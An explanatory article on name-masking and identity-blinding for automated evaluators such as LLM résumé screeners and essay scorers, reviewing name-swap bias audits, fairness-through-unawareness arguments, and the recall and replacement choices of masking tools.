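# Name-masking and identity-blinding in automated text evaluation: how it is done and how well it works

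## What it means to blind an automated evaluator

Identity-blinding means removing names and other signs of the author's identity (pronouns, photographs, addresses, affiliations) from a text before anyone judges it. Many scientific conferences do this through double-blind review, in which reviewers do not learn who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. In single-blind review, only the reviewers' identities are hidden. Identity-blinding is now also used with automated evaluators, which are language models or other programs that read a text and return a score, ranking or decision about it or its author. The simplest way to blind an automated evaluator is name-masking, which means deleting personal names or replacing each one with a neutral placeholder such as [PERSON], and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

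Employers use automated evaluators to sift job applications. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited makers of recruitment software. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes tools that score a candidate's competencies and skills from written applications and CVs. The ICO then talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers who automate recruitment probably let software make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. When no person checks a score, any error in it affects the applicant uncorrected.

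Essay scoring works similarly. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The model had learned to mark from 480 argumentative essays on two other questions. It scored each new essay from 0.5 to 5.0, and Gayed converted the scores into low, medium and high bands.

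The AI reviewer used at AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, only just counts as an automated evaluator. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, although the senior committee members who did make recommendations could read them. The conference used double-blind review, and the organisers checked, among other things, whether the AI reviews revealed who had written the papers.

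### Why a name can move a score

Some developers deliberately build software that responds to names. The ICO (2024) reported that certain recruitment tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking.

A language model needs no such feature, because it learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text, where particular names appear alongside particular pronouns, occupations, praise and complaints. A model that predicts well will pick up these regularities whether or not they are useful for hiring. *MISGENDERED* (2023) raised the possibility that models memorise links between specific names and pronouns. *You are grounded!* (2020) describes a hypothetical CV-screening system that rejects a candidate called Donald because of the negative sentiment the model attaches to his name. When such a model scores a résumé, the name feeds into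 the answer along with the degree and job titles, and nothing in the model marks it as irrelevant.

Later rounds of training, meant to make a model behave well, can change these associations again. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) hypothesises that the original training text favoured white candidates and that these later rounds pushed models towards favouring minority-coded names.

 

A name can therefore help either group, and only measurement can show which. Even-handed output also does not prove that the association is gone. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measure a model's internal estimate of a person's competence separately from its visible answers. They report that demographic details can shift the estimate even where the answers show no difference.

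### Identifiers and proxies

A text can reveal identity through more than a name. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote matched résumés with the same work history, education and skills. One version describes Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) as an "understanding" professional and people manager, while its counterpart describes Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) as a "technical" professional and technical lead. Every version also ends with a clause about affiliations and, for some ethnic groups, a language.

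The name, honorific and pronouns are direct identifiers because they name a person or state their group. The adjectives and language are proxies, which correlate with a group without stating it. A hobby, school or turn of phrase can also be a proxy. Membership of a society for Black engineers is close to a direct identifier because it almost states the person's group.

Names are also hard to classify, because a name identifies a person without stating a gender or ethnicity. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) treats the name as an ordinary feature from which an algorithm can infer gender. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as any characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which is broad enough to include names. For discussing masking,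 it is more useful to group names with the direct identifiers, since masking removes those first.

Some proxies work only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender even if no single visit does. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the writing style of a student essay can stand in for the student's background.

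### The name effect and the group gap

The name effect is the change in a text's score when only the name on it changes. Researchers measure it with a name-swap test, scoring the same text under different names. The group gap is the difference in average score between real groups of authors, whatever its causes. If a firm finds that women's applications score lower on average than men's, it has found a group gap, but it doesn't yet know whether the names affected the scores.

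A simple sum connects the two:

**G = N + P + Q**

The group gap, G, is group A's average score minus group B's. N is the effect of names, P is the effect of proxies irrelevant to the task, and Q is the difference between the groups in the quality the evaluator should assess. Perfect name-masking reduces N to zero and leaves P and Q unchanged.

Suppose the name effect N is 0.1 points, P is 0.2 and Q is 0.3. Group A then scores 0.6 points higher than group B. Masking removes the whole name effect, but 0.5 points, or five sixths of the gap, remain. If the name effect instead favours group B, the lower-scoring group, so that N is -0.1, the gap starts at 0.4 points and masking widens it to 0.5.

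| Direction of the name effect | N | P | Q | Gap before masking | Gap after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the higher-scoring group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Favours the lower-scoring group | -0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The gap widened because the names had been offsetting part of a difference that came from elsewhere, so the wider gap is no sign that masking failed. A gap of zero before masking wouldn't show that the names had no effect. If N were -0.5, it would cancel P and Q exactly, and an auditor who compared only averages would see no gap until masking opened one of 0.5.

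Whether to remove such an offset is a question of values. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* takes the strict view that a screener that systematically favours either group violates equal treatment. Someone who thinks P is unfair could reply that the name effect partly compensated for it, so masking would remove the compensation and leave the unfairness.

Full identity-blinding also tries to remove P. Removing every irrelevant proxy and nothing else would reduce the gap in both examples to 0.3. In real text, irrelevant proxies are rarely so easy to separate from relevant content. A line about speaking Arabic correlates with a group but may also be a qualification for the job, and Keita and colleagues concede that some of the activities they added could look professionally relevant.

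### Where the sum breaks down

The sum assumes that the parts do not interact, but they easily might. For example, an evaluator might add a single 0.3-point bonus if anything in a résumé suggests that the applicant belongs to group A. If applicants' names and club memberships both suggest group A, deleting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still triggers the bonus. Deleting both removes the full 0.3 points, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the bonus is due to the name.

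The same problem arises in the more formal accounting of *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), which splits the total causal effect of a characteristic such as race on a résumé's score into a direct effect and two indirect paths. One path runs through job-relevant qualifications (education and work experience) and the other through proxies, which include name and address. Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so the size of each path depends on which the analyst changes first. The paper calculates the effects in both orders and averages them. Applied to the imaginary bonus, this method would credit 0.15 points to the name and 0.15 to the club. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it predicts the effect of name-masking poorly, because masking the name would not change the score in this example.

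Their total effect also differs from G because it counts only what the characteristic itself causes. G is a raw group gap, so it includes the effects of anything else that differs between the groups, such as the applicants' average age.

The other weak point is Q, because people often disagree about what counts as quality. A TOEFL essay should show command of English, but in a chemistry report fluency might be irrelevant, and a gap that came from it would move from Q to P. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a less innocent example, in which an employer demands more education than a job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. An evaluator's training target can have a similar problem, since the past grades or hiring decisions used as a proxy for merit may reflect earlier injustice. Yu and colleagues describe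 the way they sort features into qualifications and proxies as one plausible choice among several. Moving 0.1 points from Q to P changes how much of the remaining gap should be removed, but not the gap itself or the effect of masking.

### Fairness through unawareness

Masking rests on an idea older than language models, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. By this definition, a system is fair if it does not explicitly use the sensitive characteristic. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) writes the condition as M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ), where M is the model, θ its parameters, X the input, and X∖A the same input without the explicit mention of a social group. The output should be the same with or without the mention. An evaluator that receives only masked text automatically meets this condition for whatever the masking removed.

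The approach developed around tabular data. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lending model that uses age, gender and credit score, where unawareness means deleting the gender column. It also describes the dispute over the Apple Card, in which married couples noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender, which could be true but would not explain the difference.

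In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) set out the classic objection to "fairness through blindness", which is that other features can encode the one removed. They call this redundant encoding. For example, deleting the fields for a Facebook user's sex and for whether the user is interested in men or women almost surely does not hide that the user is gay, because the rest of the profile, including the list of friends, still indicates it. The encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

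Many weak clues can together reveal a sensitive characteristic, as the *Classification* chapter explains. If a feature follows a bell curve in two equally large groups whose averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the best possible guess from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time. With k independent features of this kind, the success rate is Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a hundred of them raise it to about 84%. A program trained without the sensitive characteristic can therefore infer it from the remaining features and make essentially the same decisions as before.

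The objection applies to language models in a slightly different form. An employer who masks résumés does not usually retrain the model on masked text. The model has already learned from documents full of names, genders and nationalities, so it is "unaware" only of what a given résumé leaves out. Anthis and colleagues argue that real unawareness is impossible for such models, and that more aggressive scrubbing also damages the text. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" prevents the reader from inferring that she probably went to Brazil.

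Masking can still be useful despite redundant encoding. An evaluator could recover the author's group from the masked text without its score depending on the group. A leakage test measures how well a model or a person can guess the group from that text, but it doesn't show whether the group affects the score. Even when the group is easy to guess, masking removes N, provided the evaluator doesn't rely more on the proxies once the name is removed.

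Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative based on comparing people. Someone defines a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is small when they are alike for the task at hand. A fair system M must satisfy D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where D measures how differently the system treats them. If two résumés differ only in the name, their distance should be zero, so the rule requires identical treatment and therefore a name effect of zero. If they differ in school or phrasing, someone has to decide how much that difference should count, and Dwork and colleagues name justifying such a distance as one of the hardest parts of their framework.

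## Measuring how much a name changes the score

Economists developed the name-swap test, which they call a correspondence experiment, to study discrimination by human employers. In a famous 2004 example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses this experiment as one of its templates. Such experiments are easier to run on language models, because a tester can submit hundreds of thousands of applications and can submit the same one twice without the first submission affecting the second.

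### How to run the test

The tester first needs names that signal a group. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked ChatGPT for popular names and used 110 male first names, 110 female first names and 110 surnames. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, chose names more carefully. According to their supplement, they sampled 100,000 names from North Carolina's public voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from a name, and kept the twenty names per group that most strongly signalled each of eight groups. They also asked the language models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group. Without this check, a finding of no effect is hard to interpret, because the evaluator may not have recognised the group.

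Next, the tester holds the rest of the text fixed. This is easy with invented résumés, but in a real application, an applicant renamed from Michael to Emily might still mention being a father. Gaebler and colleagues replaced such remarks with placeholders, matched titles and pronouns to the new name, and swapped each applicant's college for one of three comparable Texas universities. They therefore measured the combined effect of several direct identifiers, and their figures may overstate the effect of the name alone.

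An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used randomisation instead of matched copies. They built about 361,000 fictitious résumés by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real ones, then randomly assigned names. In a sample that large, every group has almost the same average qualifications, so a difference in average scores must come from the names.

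If the evaluator compares candidates side by side, the tester also has to vary their order. The models Rozado tested chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, so a tester who always listed the woman first would have mistaken much of this order effect for a preference for women. Rozado showed the models each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time, so that each gender came first equally often.

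Swapping the order can still miss a small name effect, as Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) illustrate with a simple model of choice in *Fragile preferences*. Suppose two CVs are equally good, one name is worth an extra 0.1 points, and first place is worth an extra 0.2. If the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, is set to zero, the model picks whichever candidate comes first. Each name wins once, and the name seems to have no effect. At a higher temperature the answers vary, and the favoured name wins more than half the time. With the amount of randomness in Yin and colleagues' example, it would win 62.5% of the time.

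The tester then repeats the comparison with many names, because a difference between two names could come from the groups they suggest or from the particular names. Yin and colleagues compared names that all suggested White Americans, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, still chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials. If one of the two had been a woman's name, the same result would have looked like gender bias. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty names per group and found that individual names had little effect beyond the group they signalled.

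Prompt wording also needs to be varied, since a model may react to incidental phrasing. Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce four rewordings of their instructions by translating them into another language and back, then tested each on GPT-3.5. The name effects varied across the rewordings only a little more than chance would explain. In early trials, they also found that ratings of the same application varied by around half a point on a five-point scale from one run to the next. With that much variation, they could not reliably detect the average differences of 0.1 points they were looking for from a single pair of scores.

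Finally, the tester analyses the differences within pairs. With scores, this means subtracting one from the other and averaging. With yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs that received different decisions carry any information. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and n the total number of pairs. Then:

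**gap = (b − c) / n**

**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)**

The second formula is McNemar's test. If names had no net effect, b and c would be about equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports b = 953 and c = 443 among 24,024 pairs. That gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names and a χ² of about 186, which is far too large to be explained by chance.

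### What the tests found

Rozado tested 22 models on 70 occupations, with ten job descriptions for each occupation. Language models wrote all the CVs. Each model saw a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. The models picked the CV with the woman's name in 56.9% of roughly 30,700 choices, and each of the 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin.

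Because of the swap, a model that judged only the CVs, or only their position, would have picked each gender exactly half the time, so the excess comes from the names. The woman must have won both rounds in at least 13.8% of the pairs, since a pair that each gender wins once adds nothing to the excess.

When Rozado (2025, preprint) asked the same models to score each CV separately from 1 to 10, the effect almost disappeared. CVs with men's names averaged 8.61 and those with women's names averaged 8.65. No single model showed a significant difference.

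An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Black women scored 0.379 points higher than White men with similar qualifications, White women scored 0.223 points higher, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower. The team later also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. In their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers report that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

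Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, they made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The models read the résumé and interview transcript, wrote a summary and rated the candidate from 1 to 5. Across the 11 models in the final study, women and non-White candidates scored slightly higher on average.

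Because these applications are as messy as real ones, the result is more convincing than another test on invented résumés. But they come from one profession and one district, where 45% of the applicants were Black. To check whether the setting mattered, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 showed much the same pattern.

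### From favouring White names to favouring Black ones

An earlier test found a strong preference in the opposite direction. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to convert the job description and every résumé into numbers, rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's, and pick the top ones. Adding a name changes a résumé's numbers, so it can move the résumé up or down the ranking.

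Wilson and Caliskan ran such searches for nine occupations with over 500 publicly available résumés, and the models favoured White and male names. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that the models selected White names more often in 85.1% of tests, Black names more often in 8.6%, and both equally often in 6.3%. These percentages are shares of tests, regardless of the margin in each test, so they aren't comparable with Rozado's 56.9%.

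*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* measured the effect of names on 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read a real job posting and a candidate profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured White names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points economists had found in a field experiment with 108 large US companies.

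None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but in a test of 14 models, gaps that small could easily arise by chance. The other four showed no significant difference. The gender results shifted similarly. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

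| Test | Texts | Task | Names favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Over 500 public résumés | Find the résumés closest to a job description | White and male |
| An and colleagues | About 361,000 fictitious résumés | Score from 0 to 100 | Female; Black men scored lowest |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 real applications, eight versions of each | Rate from 1 to 5 | Female and non-White, slightly |
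| Rozado | AI-written CVs for 70 occupations | Choose one of two | Female |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles | Yes or no to a phone screen | White and male in GPT-3.5; mostly Black and female, or neither, in later models |

### Why the direction varies

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the later rounds of training, which were meant to correct bias, are responsible. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests the same explanation, but neither study compared the same model before and after that training. The pattern is also inconsistent within model families. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names of all 14 models, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 favoured White names, the later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear preference.

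More seriously, the case for a reversal among chat models rests on GPT-3.5 alone, and other researchers got different results from it. An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalised Black men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minorities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other studies that tested the same dated version of GPT-3.5 on résumé screening. One found extensive gender and racial bias and the other found neither. The model's age can't explain that disagreement, so the details of the task must matter too.

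One such detail is whether the model scores candidates or chooses between them. A gap of 0.04 points on a ten-point scale is tiny, and if the model gives whole numbers, it could mean that one CV in 25 moved by a single point. A model that must choose one of two nearly equal candidates cannot declare a tie, so a very slight preference can decide its choice. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, which probably made the name matter more than it would among applicants of mixed quality, though finalists for real jobs are often closely matched too.

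The pass mark also affects which candidates' results a name can change. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, so a name could change its decision only for candidates near the bottom of the ranking. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, accepted only 13%, so a name could change its decision only for candidates near the top. A name might well have a different effect at the two ends, in which case the two models' gaps don't measure quite the same thing.

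The models Rozado tested favoured women in all 70 occupations, and the result was statistically significant for all but carpenters. They tended to favour women more in jobs that employ more women (the correlation was 0.48). This looks like a general preference for women combined with a stereotype about who does which job. An and colleagues found higher scores for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. The bonus for women was larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas. They call this difference only suggestive, because five states are too few to show that politics is the cause.

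When Rozado strengthened the gender signal by adding a line stating each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Candidates with pronouns after their names were chosen over candidates without them 53% of the time. This helped both men with "he/him" and women with "she/her", so part of the effect comes from listing pronouns at all.

Published results are therefore a poor guide for an employer using a different model and prompt. The newest model in these studies dates from April 2026. Anyone who wants to know how much names change scores in their own system has to test it with the prompt, texts and pass mark they use.

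### How a small difference changes a shortlist

Even a difference of 0.3 points out of 100 can change an applicant's chance of being shortlisted. An and colleagues calculated the effect if an employer shortlisted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Black men's chance of being shortlisted was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of similar White men. Black women's chance was 1.7 points higher and White women's was 1.4 points higher.

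A worked example shows how this can happen. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so in the simplest case, an average loss of 0.3 points means that 6% of Black men lost five points and the others lost nothing (0.06 × 5 = 0.3). Suppose 1,000 Black men apply, and 350 of them would have scored at least 80 under White names, including 250 who would have scored exactly 80. If the losses are spread evenly, 6% of the 250, or 15 men, drop to 75 and miss the shortlist. The number shortlisted falls from 350 to 335, a drop of 1.5 percentage points, which is close to the real estimate.

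The effect depends heavily on how many people score just above the pass mark. If only 50 of the men had scored exactly 80, three of them would have lost a place with the same average drop in score. Gaebler and colleagues similarly found differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest at the strictest pass marks.

VoxDev's article extrapolates An and colleagues' figures to the US labour force and estimates that the effects could reach about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in entry-level jobs alone. The estimate applies results from one model and one pass mark to the whole country, so it's best read as a rough indication of scale.

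### What an average near zero can hide

A small average effect can also hide larger effects in subgroups. An and colleagues first grouped everyone who was female or Black into a single "minority" category, which scored only 0.099 points above White men. Within that category, Black and White women scored higher than White men, while Black men scored lower by about three times the combined difference. An auditor who saw only the combined figure would have concluded that the model slightly favoured minorities and missed the penalty for Black men.

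Opposite effects can also cancel out within a group. GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. But its answer was yes for only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 1,421. Together, these made up nearly 12% of all pairs, even though the two candidates in each pair had identical qualifications.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage system for scoring résumés. They made eight versions of each résumé, with different names. One model summarised each version in four sentences, and a second model scored the candidate's fit from 1 to 10. In one condition the second model, GPT-4o-mini, saw only the last sentence of the summary, which described how well the candidate suited the job. No racial or gender group did significantly better on average, but for 57% of candidates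 the eight versions did not all get the same score. With a pass mark of 6, two versions of the same candidate received different decisions 8.8% of the time.

Not all of these differences come from names. Nghiem and colleagues also generated every summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the wording of the last sentence, a rerun with the same name also greatly changed it. Names mostly seem to affect judgements that were already unstable. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed, so some of GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 split decisions may be noise too. A tester who wants to count the people affected by a name needs to know how often the decision changes when the name stays the same.

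In the two-stage experiment, the summaries almost never contained the candidate's first name and never contained surnames or gendered pronouns, so the second model was already nearly identity-blind. However, the first model's choice of words could still pass differences on to the second. An employer who uses several models in sequence therefore has to mask the résumé before the first model processes it.

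Masking removes both favourable and unfavourable name effects. If GPT-3.5 read An and colleagues' résumés without names, the penalty for Black men and the bonus for women would both disappear. An employer who masks names to help women could therefore end up shortlisting fewer of them. The test compares names only with each other, so it doesn't show whether nameless résumés would score like those of the favoured group, like those of the penalised group or somewhere in between. With a fixed pass mark, this affects how many people get through. Adding a nameless version of each résumé to the test would show where those scores fall.

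Rozado tried masking the names by replacing them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". When he gave each label equally often to the CVs that had carried men's and women's names, both groups won equally often. This was more a check on the experiment than a test of masking, since the CVs contained no other signs of gender. However, the labels themselves affected the results. Candidate A won 52.3% of the time, and 12 of the 22 models significantly preferred A while two preferred B.

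## Finding and replacing the identity cues in a text

To mask a batch of applications or essays, an organisation lists what to hide, detects each item, replaces it, checks a sample by hand, and withholds from the evaluator both the key that links each masked text to its author and any record of the authors' gender or ethnicity. Detection is the hardest step, because many names are also ordinary words and a single missed name can reveal the author's group.

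### Deciding what to hide

Masking starts with every form of the author's name, including initials and nicknames. It then covers titles such as Ms and Mr, pronouns, and gendered job titles. *Detect and Perturb* (2021), a paper on neutralising texts such as reference letters, lists replacements like "chair" for "chairwoman" and "first-year student" for "freshman".

Email addresses usually repeat the author's name, and so do many links. A link is a bigger problem if the evaluator can browse the web, because the link may lead to the author's home page.

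Other cues sit outside the main text. Word-processor and PDF files often store the author's name in their metadata (hidden information about the file), and applicants tend to put their name in the file name. Sending only the extracted plain text, labelled with a random number, removes both, along with any photograph or scanned signature, but not a typed signature at the end of a letter or a surname at the top of every page.

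Research papers and grant applications also reveal who wrote them through self-citations, such as "In our earlier work (Haddad, 2023), we showed". Deleting the reference would leave the claim without support, so the usual fix is to describe the earlier work as if someone else had done it, as in "Haddad (2023) showed". The detector then must not mask cited authors' names, or it will make the bibliography unusable.

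The list of cues to mask must also specify what to keep. California prosecutors must make their initial charging decision from a police report that omits names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe bc2, a program they built to mask these reports. They added hair, eye colour and precise locations to the state's list, since a neighbourhood can suggest a person's race. But they argue that a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English should probably stay, because the prosecutor may need the exact quotation. These reports are read by people, but an automated evaluator would need the same kind of list.

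### Detecting the cues

The oldest detectors use pattern rules. A rule for email addresses looks for characters followed by an @ sign and a domain, which works well because nearly all email addresses have that format. Names have no fixed format, so rule-based programs compare words with lists of known names and tend to miss any name that isn't listed.

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained on texts in which people marked the names, places and organisations. It uses the surrounding words, so it can distinguish the name in "Will led the project" from the verb in "the project will end". Microsoft's Presidio, a free masking tool, combines a recogniser with pattern rules.

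A dedicated classifier does a similar job but is trained specifically to find personal information. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, is small enough to run on a laptop. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token one of 33 labels. One label marks background text, and the other 32 combine eight categories, such as person, address and email, with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item only one token long. The program picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text instead of labeling each token separately. This makes it less likely to mask "Mariam" and leave "Haddad" unmasked.

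None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers pronouns, schools or nationalities, and adding one requires further training. In OpenAI's tests on short invented sentences, the model found 99.4% of names when the preceding words hinted at what was coming, but only 88.5% when the name stood alone, as it usually does at the top of a résumé. OpenAI advises extra caution in human resources and education, where missed names and unnecessary deletions can both cause harm.

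The last option is to ask a general-purpose language model to return the text with the identity cues replaced. bc2 does this with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Such a model can follow detailed instructions, like hiding street addresses but keeping the county. It can also make unrequested changes, so bc2 compares the new text with the original and tries again if more than about a tenth of the characters differ, not counting the expected placeholders. Models that rewrite more freely, for example to neutralise an author's style, can produce odder results. The system in *Detect and Perturb* once mistakenly produced "Her" and then changed it to an invented name, "Heragur".

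Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, compared detectors of all these kinds on hospital notes containing invented names, addresses and other identifiers. In the results below, recall is the share of identifying words that the detector found, and precision is the share of the words it flagged that were identifying.

| Detector | Type | Recall | Precision | Words per second |
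|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyDeid | Pattern rules and word lists | 68% | 67% | 4,490 |
| Presidio | Named-entity recogniser | 91% | 61% | 4,931 |
| BERT | Classifier trained on 1,000 similar notes | 99% | 99% | 2,048 |
| Llama-70B | General language model with a prompt | 97% | 75% | 10 |

BERT, a small and fairly old language model, did best, though it had an advantage because it was trained on the same type of notes. Llama-70B masked too much and was slow. Zambare and colleagues cite an older estimate that people redact 250 to 350 words a minute, which would make Llama-70B only about twice as fast as a person.

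The ranking was different on police reports. Walia and colleagues found that Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of 1,067 reports, and Privacy Filter did so in 66.6%. The figure was 22.8% for GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool that used the language model GPT-5.4, and 2.1% for bc2.

These figures can be consistent with the 98% recall that OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter on a standard test set. If a detector finds 98% of name mentions and its errors are independent, its chance of finding all 50 mentions in a report is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two thirds of such reports would still contain a name. For blinding, the share of texts with a missed name is more useful than recall, because one name may be enough to reveal an identity to the evaluator.

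The result for bc2 is probably a little inflated, because Walia and colleagues improved its instructions after studying its errors on the same reports they used for the final test. But the version before those changes missed a name in 11.1% of reports, which was still much better than the ready-made tools.

### Choosing a replacement

The simplest method is to delete the identity cues. This leaves no new word for the evaluator to react to, but it breaks sentences. A placeholder such as [PERSON] preserves the grammar. However, if everyone in a reference letter becomes [PERSON], the evaluator can't tell the applicant from the manager.

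Consistent pseudonyms solve this problem by giving each person one label or invented name throughout. bc2 keeps a running list of the people it has masked, so the same person gets the same label in every document about a case.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) compares several kinds of replacement using GPT-4o mini. On a test of reasoning about long stories with several characters, the model scored 0.70 when each person or place had its own numbered label, 0.58 when each became a general category such as [CITY], and 0.52 when everything became the same redaction mark. The test requires keeping track of which character did what, and using a single mark for everyone removes that information.

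Some of the difference comes from the scoring, however. Before marking the model's answers, Deußer and colleagues turned the labels in them back into the original names, which they could only do if each label stood for one thing. An evaluator that returns a score has no names to restore, so this part of the penalty wouldn't apply.

With embedding models, deletion may work slightly better than numbered placeholders. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, found that deletion did better for nine of 14 models, worse for three and equally well for two. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten sets of short paragraphs. They also found that the wording of the placeholder affected the results, because the model treats it as part of the text.

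The fourth option is to give every applicant the same ordinary name, such as Sam Taylor. The text then reads naturally, and the name can't directly favour one applicant. But the name still suggests a certain kind of person, and an evaluator might react differently to a Sam Taylor who chairs an Arab American society than to one who chairs a rowing club. The method also fails when the evaluator compares two applicants side by side, since they need different labels. Such comparisons should be run twice, with the labels swapped the second time, because Rozado found a preference for "Candidate A".

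When an evaluator scores one text at a time, a sensible default is to replace every author's name with [APPLICANT] and every other person's name with a consistent label.

### Masking one paragraph in stages

Suppose an application includes this invented paragraph:

> Ms Mariam Haddad (mariam.haddad@mail) runs the records team at a hospital in Dearborn. Her manager, Tom Reed, credits her with halving the backlog. As chairwoman of the Arab American Women's Health Network, she wrote its patient guide in English and Arabic.

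Each row of the table adds one more level of masking to the levels above it.

| What the masker hides | Change to the paragraph | What still hints at identity |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the running text | "Mariam Haddad" becomes [APPLICANT] and "Tom Reed" becomes [PERSON A] | The email address still contains her full name |
| Contact details | The address becomes [EMAIL] | "Ms", "her", "she" and "chairwoman" show her gender |
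| Titles, pronouns and gendered job titles | "Ms" disappears, "she" becomes "they" and "chairwoman" becomes "chair" | The name of the network almost states her gender and ethnicity |
| Places and group names | "A hospital in Dearborn" becomes "a hospital", and the network becomes "a health network" | Arabic is a proxy for ethnicity |
| Languages | "English and Arabic" becomes "two languages" | Very little, apart from the fact that the applicant knows a second language |

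The final version reads:

> [APPLICANT] ([EMAIL]) runs the records team at a hospital. Their manager, [PERSON A], credits them with halving the backlog. As chair of a health network, they wrote its patient guide in two languages.

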